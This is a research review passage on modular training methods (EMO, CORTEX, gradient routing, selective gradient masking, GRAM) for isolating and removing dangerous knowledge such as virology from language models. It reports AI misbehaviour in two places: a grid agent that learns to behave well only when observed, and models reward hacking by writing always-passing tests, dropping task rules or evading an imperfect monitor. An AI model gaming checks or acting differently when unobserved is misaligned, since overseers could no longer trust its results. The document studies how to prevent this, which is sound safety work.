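Grouping EMO's tokens by choice of expert produced groups that corresponded to subjects such as health, US politics, and film and music reviews. Claude Code, an AI tool, wrote the descriptions of these groups. Better evidence comes from 20 million web documents already sorted into 24 subjects. The standard model used its experts in similar ways for most pairs of subjects, with a cosine similarity above 0.6. In EMO, the similarity was usually below 0.4, especially in the later layers.

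These tests show that a subject's experts are nearly sufficient for that subject, but deleting them may not remove the knowledge, because other experts may hold it too. Wang and colleagues did not test what knowledge EMO loses when a subject's experts are deleted. As ideas for future work, they suggest that developers could disable experts for gambling or adult content in products for children, or restrict access to biomedical knowledge. Another of their ideas is that an overseer could investigate when a mathematics question activates experts for creative writing.

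A developer can also impose the pool rule late in training. Wang and colleagues applied it to a standard model only during the final 50 billion tokens. With 16 experts, that model scored 35.4% on MMLU, 4.5 points below EMO. Applying the rule late therefore makes a model somewhat modular, but less so than applying it from the start.

### Scarce resources and separable tasks

Béna and Goodman (2025) studied when modules specialize, using networks with two groups of units and two digits as input. When each group received only its own digit, specialization depended mainly on the number of connections between the groups, because a group could get information about the other digit only through them. When both groups received both digits, specialization depended mainly on the number of units, and the groups specialized once each was too small to recognize both digits by itself.

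A router can send any token to any expert, so experts in a language model are more like the groups that receive both digits. If the comparison holds, training puts little pressure on large experts with spare capacity to specialize by subject. EMO's pools may work partly by limiting how many experts each document can use.

The task also has to be divisible. Specialization was stronger when the two groups had to recognize letters from separate sets, since learning one set helped less with the other. Expert modules are therefore less likely to separate subjects that overlap, such as dangerous virology and the rest of biology.

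Béna and Goodman also measured specialization at each step of the computation and found that it changed. In densely connected networks, it dropped as soon as the groups exchanged information. When one digit appeared before the other, the group whose own digit had not yet appeared began to process the visible one. A module's label can therefore be right at one step and wrong a few steps later, at least in networks this simple, so an overseer would have to test it at more than one step.

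### Competition inside an ordinary layer

Rossigneux and Haroun create this kind of scarcity in an image classifier without adding a router. They divide a layer of 512 units into four groups and set all but the group with the strongest overall activations to zero. One extra loss term encourages one group to be clearly the strongest for each image, and another encourages even use of the groups over many images. Neither term uses class labels, although the main task does.

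On ImageNet-100, the resulting network classified 57.8% of the images correctly, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary one. Rossigneux and Haroun measured specialization by the mutual information between an image's class and the winning group. This is 0 if the winner doesn't depend on the class, and reaches its maximum of ln 4 (about 1.39) if the class determines the winner and all four groups win equally often. It was 0.65 with competition and 0.04 in the ordinary network. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a group about three times as often as expected by chance.

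They then assigned each class to the group that won most often for it. Next, they switched off one group at a time and measured how much accuracy fell on that group's classes compared with all others. The table gives the results in percentage points for two hidden layers near the output.

| Layer and training | Drop on own classes | Drop on other classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last, competition | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
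| Second-to-last, ordinary | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Last, competition | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |
| Last, ordinary | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |

In the second-to-last layer, competition raised the mutual information about eighteenfold but barely changed the difference between the two drops. Switching off a group harmed other classes less than in the ordinary network, but it also harmed the group's own classes less. Competition helped much more in the last hidden layer, though removing a group there still lowered accuracy by nine points on classes assigned to other groups. An overseer should therefore not use how closely a group's activity follows a class to judge how cleanly the group can be removed.

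### Modules that developers name in advance

Labels can set each module's purpose in advance. *CORTEX* (Meng, Tang and Wong, 2026) uses them to form modules inside dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Every training example needs a label for its subject, such as law or code. The method divides the weights into small groups, such as the weights of one attention head, and computes how each subject's data would change each group. A group that all subjects would change in the same direction moves towards a shared module, while a group that one subject would change strongly and in a different direction from the others moves towards that subject's module.

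A group's score for a subject's module is that subject's share of the total size of the changes, minus the average cosine similarity between that subject's change and the other subjects' changes. Its score for the shared module is the average similarity between all pairs of changes. Suppose law and code would change a group by amounts of 3 and 1. If the directions of the changes are unrelated, the scores are 0.75 for law, 0.25 for code and 0 for the shared module. If the directions are identical, the scores are −0.25, −0.75 and 1. A group can belong partly to several modules, and each subject's data changes the group in proportion to how much it belongs to that subject's module and the shared one.

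Meng and colleagues applied this to Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, using six subjects. Removing a subject's module raised the loss on that subject by an average of 0.166 and on the others by 0.006. With random assignments, the figures were 0.030 and 0.010. CORTEX's modules were far more selective, but a rise of 0.166 in loss raises perplexity by only 18%. Even without the relevant module, CORTEX's average loss on a subject was about 1.64, slightly lower than the 1.66 of the intact model with random assignments. Much of the model's knowledge of each subject must have been outside that subject's module.

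AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, name four experts after networks in the human brain: language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. They make four copies of every block in a pretrained model, including its attention layer, and a router sends each token to one copy per layer. Training has three stages:

1. They train the experts on 3,055 worked answers. GPT-4o has assigned each sentence to one of the four experts.
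2. They freeze the experts and train the router on the same answers.
3. They train the whole model on 939,000 ordinary examples without sentence labels.

The experts largely kept their division of work after the third stage. In models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, removing the logic expert greatly reduced accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, while removing the social expert slightly increased it. Removing the language expert caused large drops on most tests. On broader exams, some groups of questions depended on one expert and others on several. The mathematics problems also depended on the language expert, so an expert can be necessary for a skill without being sufficient for it.

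AlKhamissi and colleagues report that the model matches or exceeds comparable models. This is mostly true against the same four-block design trained without separate labelled stages. But the 3-billion-parameter version scored lower than a dense model trained on the same data, with 57.2% versus 58.0% on GSM8K and 45.4% versus 48.6% on MMLU. It also has to store four copies of each block.

The more common design, in which experts share the attention layer, worked less reliably. With the same labelled data, its experts specialized as intended in a model with 1 billion parameters but not in models with 1.7 billion or 3 billion. AlKhamissi and colleagues have not shown that either design works above 3 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about whether a few thousand labelled answers could organize the experts of a frontier model.

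### Specialization in ordinary language models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division of work in six language models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, that had not been trained to be modular. The study used 46 tasks in four areas: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16.

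For each pair, Han and colleagues multiplied the difference in every MLP neuron's activation between the two questions by the effect a small change in that activation would have on the answer. This method, attribution patching, quickly estimates how activation patching of each neuron would change the answer. They then took the 0.1% of neurons with the highest estimates for one task, replaced their activations with those from the alternative question, and tested the model on the other tasks.

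| Area of the selected neurons | Drop in accuracy, same area | Drop in accuracy, other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Setting the activations to zero or to their average gave similar results. These searches worked better than the localizers for arithmetic and theory of mind that Jamaa and colleagues tested, probably because the searches selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer rather than by their activity. The models kept most of their accuracy even in the affected area, so the removal was far from complete.

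Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners therefore needs a harder test than comparing its experts with each other. Removing its logic expert would have to eliminate more mathematical ability, or do less damage to other abilities, than switching off well-chosen neurons in a dense model.

### Where a dangerous skill would settle

The methods differ in who decides what a module is for and how much a developer knows before training:

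| Method | Who names the modules | How researchers test the names | What a developer knows in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMO | Analysts, after training | Keep only one subject's experts | Nothing about which expert gets which subject |
| Sparse competition | Analysts, after training | Switch off one group | The groups' boundaries, but not their classes |
| CORTEX | Developers, through labels on all the data | Remove one module | The modules' subjects, but not which weights will join them |
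| Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners | Developers, through 3,055 labelled answers | Remove one expert | The location and intended role of each expert |

After training a model with EMO, a developer could look for the experts that handle a dangerous subject by running a few relevant texts and recording which experts the router chooses. This might find the experts used for virology, but they would probably be useful for harmless medicine too. A short passage on making a toxin in a long history article would mostly train the history experts, because the whole document determines the pool of experts.

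Skills used across many subjects, such as deception, are harder to find this way. EMO would probably give a deceptive medical article and an honest one much the same pool of experts, so nothing in its training would gather deception into separate experts. A developer could use labels to separate the two kinds of article, and could even add an expert reserved for the deceptive kind, but someone would first have to recognize the deceptive examples.

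## Routing gradients so that chosen data train chosen parameters

Gradient routing also uses labels to assign a function to a module, but the label controls only which parameters learn from an example. The rest of the network still helps to process it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* with incomplete labels in mind, because developers will rarely find every dangerous text or instance of bad behaviour in their training data.

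### How the masks work

In each training step, a forward pass computes the network's output and the loss. Backpropagation then finds a gradient for each parameter, which shows how changing that parameter would affect the loss. Gradient routing leaves the forward pass alone and multiplies some of the gradients by a mask. The gradient g that reaches a node v of the network is

g(v) = Σᵤ α(v,u) · g(u) · ∂u/∂v

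where the sum covers the nodes u that v feeds into, ∂u/∂v is how strongly u responds to a small change in v, and α(v,u) is the mask on the connection between them. If every mask is 1, this is ordinary training. A mask of 0 stops anything from being learned through that connection. The masks can be different for each example.

Suppose a network has two blocks, A and B, with one weight each, a and b, and its output is ax + bx. The input x is 1 for texts about viruses and 0 for all others. Both weights start at 0, and the correct output for a virus text is 4. If the loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.25, ordinary training on one virus text raises each weight by 0.25 × 4 = 1. Switching off B then leaves half of the new knowledge in A. With gradient routing, the label "virus" sets the gradient mask to 0 for A and 1 for B. Only b rises, so switching off B removes everything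 the network learned from that text.

### Absorption

Unlabelled virus texts update both blocks, but block B may already have learned most of the answer from labelled texts. If b has reached 3.6 while a is still 0, the output for an unlabelled virus text is 3.6, so the error is only 0.4 and each weight rises by 0.1. If the developer had filtered out the labelled texts, both weights would still be 0, and the same unlabelled text would raise a by 1.

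Labelled data create features in the reserved part of the network, and those features also respond to related unlabelled data, which leaves the rest of the network less to learn. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. It could make routing better than filtering when some labels are missing. Filtering is hard to beat when no labels are missing, because the model never trains on the forbidden data.

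In the example, the two blocks still share the small remaining update equally. In a larger network, the reserved units may also get more than an equal share, because the gradient of a unit's outgoing weight is proportional to the unit's activation, and units that already detect viruses are more active on virus texts. Smaller updates and unequal shares are separate mechanisms, and the evidence that routing works is stronger than the evidence about which mechanism is responsible.

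### Separating digits in an image code

Cloud and colleagues first tested routing on an autoencoder that compresses a picture of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and then reconstructs the picture. They routed digits 0–4 to the first 16 numbers and digits 5–9 to the last 16. They also added penalties on large values in the 32 numbers and on correlations between the two halves. To test whether the halves were separate, they trained another decoder to reconstruct all the digits from the last 16 numbers alone. The table gives its average error per pixel.

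| Training of the autoencoder | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing only | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Penalties only | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Of these four versions, only the one with both routing and penalties separated the digits, probably because digits share strokes and curves. An autoencoder trained only on 5–9, with no penalties, could reconstruct 0–4 just as well (with an error of 0.08), so filtering alone would have failed here even with perfect labels. Routing was not essential, because filtering combined with a penalty on large values in the code also separated the digits, with errors of 0.27 on 0–4 and 0.11 on 5–9. Shared features could cause the same difficulty in biology, where harmless and dangerous skills overlap.

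Routing also separated two halves of the classes in CIFAR-100, but accuracy dropped significantly. Cloud and colleagues attribute the drop to the routing itself and not to the penalty.

### Removing a subject from a language model

For language models, Cloud and colleagues used a procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate. They added 64 units to the MLP in each of the first five layers of a 28-million-parameter model and trained it on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a tree, forest or woodland, about a fifth of the total. They routed each word according to how much more often it appeared in forget stories than in the others, so "tree" was routed fully, "bird" less strongly and "the" hardly at all. After training, they deleted the added units and briefly fine-tuned the model on 64 other stories to repair the damage.

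When some of the tree stories to be forgotten had no label, routing raised the loss on tree stories more than filtering did, both immediately and after retraining on 64 of them. When all of them were labeled, filtering was the most resistant to retraining. Routing also raised the loss on ordinary stories, and raised it more when more data was routed.

A comparison with DEMix, an older method, supports the idea of absorption. DEMix gives each subject its own expert and runs only that expert on the subject's data. Unlabelled tree stories went to the expert for ordinary stories, which learned about trees itself because the tree expert wasn't running. Deleting the tree expert removed the model's knowledge of trees only when every tree story had a label.

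The procedure also trained the original units against predicting the most distinctive words, by setting the mask on those units to −0.75. In one sample, the finished model wrote "they found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy", with a gap where "tree" would fit. This looks more like a suppressed word than missing knowledge. Cloud and colleagues shared this concern, but found that the model's loss was also higher than a filtered model's on words in the forget stories that they had not routed. Some of that increase could reflect general damage to the model.

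One experiment, in a model with 700 million parameters, routed the gradients from 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 MLP units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting the units raised the loss by 1.69 on biology papers relevant to weapons and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the damage wasn't selective at first. It became selective after 32 steps of repair on web text and a short retraining on two of the biology papers. The loss was then still 0.182 higher on the biology papers and 0.032 higher on web text, or about 20% and 3% in perplexity. Excluding the 20 routed tokens from the calculation only lowered the increase on the biology papers to 0.171, so the effect extended beyond the labeled words.

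### An agent that can tell when it is observed

The third demonstration tests oversight most directly. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent on a 5 × 5 grid with two special squares, Diamond and Ghost. They wanted it to go to Diamond, but in some episodes they could not check which square it had reached. At the start of each episode, each square had a fixed probability of being observed, and the agent could see which squares were. The agent could therefore learn to behave well only when observed.

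The agent's network had two experts and a gate that mixed their outputs. Reaching either the Diamond or the Ghost square earned a reward of 1. If the agent reached an observed Diamond, the episode trained the Diamond expert but not the Ghost expert, and the gate learned to favour the Diamond expert. Episodes that ended at an observed Ghost trained the Ghost expert and the gate in the same way. Episodes with an unobserved ending trained the whole network as usual. After training, Cloud and colleagues set the gate to use only the Diamond expert.

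They compared this agent with two others. The first received a penalty for reaching an observed Ghost and a reward for reaching any other special square. It learned to avoid observed Ghosts and to visit unobserved ones when they were closer than Diamond. The second learned only from episodes with a known ending, and it never learned to go straight to Diamond when the probability of observation was below 40%. The routed agent did fairly well even when that probability was 1%, and at 5% it did about as well as the other two did at 30%.

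This design is useful because observation never affects the reward. Punishing the misbehaviour that an overseer catches also rewards an agent for misbehaving where the overseer can't see. With routing, the agent gets the same reward for going to an observed Ghost as for going to an unobserved one, so it has no reason to treat them differently.

The Diamond expert almost never headed for Ghost, but it would walk into Ghost if it lay on the shortest path to Diamond. An agent trained with full knowledge of every ending, on only a tenth as many episodes, needed three to four times as many training steps to match the routed agent at 10% observation, but eventually scored about 0.2 higher.

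The task was also unusually easy to divide. Reaching Diamond and reaching Ghost take the same skill, so the experts differed in their goals, not their abilities. Cloud and colleagues suspect that tendencies like these are easier to separate than abilities, because harmful and legitimate work can require much the same knowledge, as with a criminal hacker and a security researcher. But after a tendency is removed, the remaining modules may have to act in situations that the deleted one used to handle. This was not a problem here because either expert could run the agent alone. Even on this task, the experts' specialization tended to fade during training if the gate always mixed them equally.

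### Reward hacking with an imperfect monitor

The missing labels in the grid were random, whereas a real monitor tends to miss particular kinds of misbehaviour. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested non-random misses in language models, using a method called GRAFT against reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the developer did not intend.

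GRAFT freezes a pretrained model and adds two equal sets of units, the "retain" and "forget" adapters, to every MLP. When the monitor flags an attempt at a task, that attempt trains only the forget adapter, with double the usual gradient to keep the overall pressure the same. Unflagged attempts train both adapters. Some additional training uses the retain adapter alone, so that the model can still work after the developer deletes the forget adapter at the end.

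In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers into a target number and return both its solution and the code for testing it. It could cheat by writing a test that always passed, by removing the rule that each number must appear exactly once, or by swapping in an easier problem. The monitor caught only the first kind of cheating. When Ward and colleagues penalized flagged attempts, the model stopped writing tests that always passed but removed the rule in about 26% of attempts, and the monitor flagged none of this cheating.

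Before reinforcement learning, the model cheated in 4.7% of attempts. With GRAFT, it cheated in up to 38% until Ward and colleagues deleted the forget adapter, which reduced the rate to 1.6%. The model also solved about 16 percentage points more problems than it had before reinforcement learning. When they trained the same two adapters without routing and deleted one, the model still cheated in roughly 22% of attempts, so routing contributed to the reduction in cheating.

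This is good evidence for keeping the monitor out of the reward, but weak evidence for absorption. The model never developed the kinds of cheating that the monitor missed, probably because empty tests already earned the full reward, so the forget adapter had almost no unflagged cheating to absorb.

Experiments with a 135-million-parameter model are more informative on this point. In one, the model answered simple questions and earned extra reward for using words such as "actually" and "indeed", but the monitor didn't detect "indeed". When trained with penalties, the model learned to say "indeed" constantly. Across six such tasks, models trained with GRAFT cheated less than those trained with any other method tested, counting cheating that the monitor never flagged. The GRAFT models also received a small amount of training with penalties, so routing wasn't the only influence on their behavior.

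Ward and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded programming sessions, half of which contained cheating. They labelled only a fifth of the cheating sessions. When prompted to cheat, the GRAFT model cheated on none of 99 tasks, compared with about 30% for a model trained only on honest sessions and 80% for GRAFT without routing. Without that prompt, most methods cheated on fewer than 5% of tasks, and GRAFT without routing solved more tasks than GRAFT did. Each result comes from a single training run.

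GRAFT failed in one version of a sorting task because the model cheated on every attempt, so it never produced honest solutions to learn from. Useful skills can also end up in the forget adapter, and the developer then deletes them along with the cheating.

### Selective gradient masking

In December 2025, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, published an improved version of gradient routing for removing knowledge. Selective gradient masking reserves a few attention heads and MLP units in every block of a transformer for the forget set. It divides the training data into three groups:

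| Data | Forward pass | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget | The whole network runs | Reserved ones only |
| Labelled retain | Reserved parameters are zero | All others |
| Unlabelled | The whole network runs | All |

The retain data train the network to work without the reserved parameters, which the developer sets to zero at the end. The unlabelled group contains everything the classifier can't label confidently, as well as any forget data it misses.

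The original method masked the gradients of activations, while the new one masks the gradients of parameters. A single hidden unit with activation h = wx and output y = vh shows the difference. The gradient of the incoming weight w passes through h, so masking the gradient of h stops w from learning. The gradient of the outgoing weight v is the error signal at y multiplied by h. It doesn't pass through the masked point, so v still learns from forget data. If x comes from an earlier layer, masking the gradient of h also blocks the signal to that layer, which then learns as if this unit had no effect on the output. Masking the gradients of the parameters stops both w and v from learning without blocking the signal to earlier layers.

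Shilov and colleagues first trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove the Spanish. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP units in each block for Spanish. Whenever some of the Spanish lacked labels, their method left a higher loss on Spanish than either filtering or the original gradient routing. It did better on English than the original method, but worse than filtering. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its English was about as good as that of the filtered model 80% of the way through training.

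### How much leaks into the rest of the network

Shilov and colleagues measured leakage by comparing their models with ordinary ones trained on all the English and varying amounts of Spanish. Leakage is

(Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same Spanish loss) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in training)

In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens had no label. After ablation, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage, the ratio of the second number to the first, was therefore about 0.7%. By this definition, leakage for filtering is always 100%, because a filtered model learns from unlabelled Spanish as it does from any other text. In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Leakage fell steadily as models got larger, across four sizes starting from 8 million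 parameters.

To test whether absorption was responsible, Shilov and colleagues ran new examples through a trained model without any masks and measured the gradients relative to the size of the parameters. Spanish text produced much larger gradients in the reserved parameters than English, as expected if absorption was occurring. In the other parameters, though, Spanish produced gradients only slightly smaller than English. If only size mattered, unlabelled Spanish should have leaked a lot. They suggest that the direction of the gradients matters too, but did not test this. Ward and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their small models and found no strong separation between the adapters.

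### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

A second experiment used a more realistic subject, biology. Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and labelled the articles with the site's own topic classifier. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. They again reserved one attention head and 64 MLP units per block, this time out of 4,096 units. For comparison, a weak filter removed only the biology articles from the training data, and a strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

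The table shows each model's loss as a compute penalty, which is how much less computation an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss. A negative penalty means the model did better than an ordinary one.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

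Selective masking removed the most biology and preserved more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. Shilov and colleagues report a general-knowledge penalty of 6% in their main text and 5% in an appendix. Both figures understate what a developer would lose by masking instead of filtering, because the filtered models used the time saved on biology to learn other subjects. By the same measure, the masked model's general knowledge corresponded to about 14% less computation than the weakly filtered model's.

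They then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it was as good at biology as an ordinary model. The masked and strictly filtered models each needed 92 million biology tokens, and the weakly filtered model needed 85 million. A model treated with RMU, a standard unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal representations of a subject, needed only 13 million. The original training data contained about 137 million biology tokens, so the masked model had to relearn most of the subject, while RMU had mainly hidden it. However, the masked model recovered faster at first than a weakly filtered model with similar general knowledge, which suggests that some of its biology knowledge had been hidden rather than removed.

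However, the masked model had a compute penalty of 85% on biology even before ablation. The one attention head and 64 units reserved in each block apparently could not learn the subject well, so the method worked partly by preventing learning. A looser version reserved 256 units and let biology articles update some shared parameters. Its penalty on biology was 30% before ablation and 88% afterwards, which is closer to letting a developer switch the knowledge on and off.

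### Whether leakage keeps falling in larger models

Shilov and colleagues see the fall in leakage as an encouraging sign for larger models. The trend covers only an eightfold range of model sizes, and the largest model is thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. There are also several reasons to doubt that the trend would continue.

Leakage is a proportion, and the amount of training data grew with model size. If leakage halves while the unlabelled forget data grow eightfold, four times as much knowledge leaks in absolute terms. The number of reserved units stayed at 64, so their share of each MLP fell from 12.5% in the smallest model to 3.1% in the largest. It is reassuring that a smaller share was enough, but the experiment can't separate its effect from the effects of model size and data.

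English and Spanish are also easier to separate than most subjects, because they use largely different words. Nobody has measured leakage between virology and the rest of biology, and the digit experiment suggests this leakage could be much worse. Shilov and colleagues chose the unlabelled Spanish at random, whereas a real classifier would tend to miss whatever looks least like its training examples. Reserved units trained on the obvious cases might not respond to the unusual ones.

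The true leakage may also be higher than measured. Ablation can leave a model giving Spanish words far too low a probability even if it still knows some Spanish. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other experiments by adjusting the output probabilities before measuring the loss, but not when measuring leakage.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method called GRAM. GRAM isolated knowledge better as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but every text in that comparison had a label, so the results from larger models don't settle the question.

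Filtering may also improve with size. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered medical text out of the training data for models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering became more effective as models grew. When they removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, the largest model was as bad at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Shilov and colleagues argue that larger models will need ever more accurate filters. They cite research in which roughly the same number of malicious documents corrupted models of different sizes, but planting a hidden trigger takes far less data than teaching a subject. Rathi and Radford also found that a poor classifier could still work well if they set it to remove more text and trained for longer. A fair test of routing at larger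 sizes would therefore compare it with a filter set to remove too much, not just with one that lets every unlabelled example through.

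## Removable modules for dangerous knowledge

A developer who filters virology out of the training data gets a model that can't help anyone with virology, including people who design vaccines. Serving both the public and a vetted laboratory would take two training runs, and frontier runs are very expensive. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* presents GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) as a possible way around this. The company AE Studio developed GRAM with Anthropic and announced it in July 2026. Each restricted subject gets its own small module, which the developer can leave on for some users and switch off or delete for everyone else.

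### How GRAM trains its modules

GRAM adds several small MLPs beside the ordinary MLP in every transformer block, one for each restricted subject. The ordinary MLP, attention and everything else that all texts share make up the core. The output of the MLPs in a block is

h_out = Σ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h_in)

where h_in is the token's list of numbers, E₁ is the core MLP, the other Eᵢ are the modules, and mᵢ is 1 if a module is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. There is no router. During training, the label on a text determines which module runs, and afterwards the developer chooses.

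When the model trains on restricted text, the core and the matching module both run, and the module always learns. Three settings control the rest:

- **Auxiliary spread** is the probability that a batch of restricted text also updates the core. At 0, only the virology module learns from virology papers. At 1, the core learns from all of them too.
- **Core robustness** is the probability that a random module runs, and learns, during a batch of general text. This prepares the core to work with modules on or off.
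- **Auxiliary factor** sets how often the model sees each restricted subject, relative to its natural share of the data.

### The compute ratio

A rise in loss is hard to interpret by itself, so Roland and colleagues convert losses into training time. They train an ordinary model on all the data, record its loss on each subject about 100 times along the way, and fit a curve to the results. To calculate another model's compute ratio on a subject, they take the number of steps the ordinary model took to reach that model's final loss and divide it by the number of steps the ordinary model took to reach its own final loss.

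Suppose the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps, and its loss on virology is 2.13 after 5,000 steps and 1.99 at the end. If a GRAM model has a virology loss of 2.13 with its virology module off, its compute ratio is 5,000/10,000 = 0.5. (Shilov and colleagues, in their work on selective gradient masking, would call this a compute penalty of 50%.) Loss falls quickly at first and slowly later, and in this example the second half of training lowered it by only 7%, so a ratio of 0.5 doesn't mean that half the knowledge is gone.

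In small models trained on stories, raising the auxiliary spread from 0 to 1 improved the ratio on subjects whose modules were on from 0.88 to 1.04, but it also raised the ratio on removed subjects from 0.69 to 0.89, because the core had learned them as well. Core robustness works best at intermediate values. At 0, the ratio on general stories was 0.98 with every module off but 0.87 with one on, since the modules had never run on general text. At 1, the core came to depend on having a module on, and the ratio fell to 0.79 with every module off.

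### From story topics to virology

The story models have 26 million parameters and learned from 2 million children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics had modules: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. On average, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.95 on topics it kept and 0.77 on topics it removed, compared with 0.96 and 0.78 for models trained separately on filtered data. Given a story about a boy who hears a strange whirring outside, GRAM continued it with a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off. Removal still worked with 20 topics instead of four, though slightly less well.

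GRAM also has the same limits as filtering. With all four modules off, its ratio on stories about bygone eras was still 0.90, the same as for a model that had never trained on that topic. The other 44 topics evidently contain most of what a model needs to predict such stories.

In the more realistic test, models with 800 million parameters trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's specialized code. Each module was a tenth as wide as the core MLP. A single training run with four modules gives 2⁴ = 16 configurations, which would take 16 runs to produce by filtering.

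The table gives Roland and colleagues' compute ratios, averaged over one configuration with every restricted subject removed and four that each keep one. To imitate an attacker, they also fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens of the removed subject. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that makes a trained model's predictions on chosen subjects as uncertain as possible.

| Method | General text | Subjects kept | Subjects removed | Removed, after fine-tuning |
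|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (five models) | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Filtering plus adapters | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

GRAM removed about as much knowledge as filtering did and resisted the attack almost as well, while MaxEnt mostly hid the knowledge. GRAM's better score on the subjects it kept is not a clear advantage over filtering, because its training sampled restricted text at three or four times that text's natural share. Roland and colleagues did this because their way of combining gradients had weakened the modules' training.

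The ratio for removed subjects varied widely around the average. With only the virology module on, it was 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. Together with the overall average, these figures imply a ratio of roughly 0.7 for virology when its own module is off. The model would then still predict virology papers about as well as an ordinary model 70% of the way through training. One likely reason for the high ratios is that the general web text contained plenty about viruses and computer security. Lisp was the exception because Roland and colleagues had removed it from the general code.

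### The case for adapters

The strongest alternative to GRAM also takes about as much compute as one training run. A developer trains a model on general data only, freezes it, and then trains a separate LoRA adapter (a set of small additional matrices) for each restricted subject. In the table, this method removed knowledge at least as well as GRAM and held up slightly better under fine-tuning. That makes sense, because the frozen model was never trained on the restricted data, whereas GRAM's core was trained on about half of the restricted batches.

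Roland and colleagues note that their setting suits adapters, which may lack the capacity to learn from much more data. The module's form seems to matter little. When they also built GRAM with LoRA-style modules and the rival method with small MLPs, in models with 100 million parameters, each training method gave similar results with either form.

GRAM did better than adapters when several subjects were on at once. Going from the virology module alone to all four modules lowered GRAM's ratio on virology from 0.99 to 0.95 and on general text from 0.96 to 0.90. With adapters, the same change lowered the ratios from 0.95 to 0.78 and from 0.95 to 0.76. The adapters interfered with one another, as might be expected given that each had trained alone. GRAM's modules had never run together either, though, and Roland and colleagues can't yet explain the difference. Their results for this model cover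 six of the 16 configurations. GRAM's advantage here would matter little to a developer who only ever needs one restricted subject at a time.

GRAM also did better when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the data and trained models with 400 million parameters. Filtering and adapters treated unlabelled text as general text, while GRAM ran the core and every module on it and updated them all. The table gives compute ratios with all restricted subjects removed.

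| Method | General text | Subjects removed | Removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Filtering plus adapters | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Roland and colleagues attribute GRAM's advantage over filtering to absorption, but fine-tuning cut that advantage from 0.25 to 0.09, so some of the knowledge GRAM appeared to remove was only hidden. The test also favours GRAM. A developer with labels for half the data would normally use them to train a classifier and label the rest, instead of assuming that everything unlabelled is harmless. The classifier's mistakes would follow a pattern, and Roland and colleagues leave such non-random errors to future work.

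### Scaling to 5 billion parameters

GRAM performed about as well as filtering at seven model sizes. These runs left virology on and removed the other three subjects, so they don't show how the effect of removing virology changes with model size. The table gives average compute ratios on the removed subjects for three of the sizes. Roland and colleagues trained only one model per method at the largest size.

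| Parameters | GRAM | Filtering | GRAM, after fine-tuning | Filtering, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

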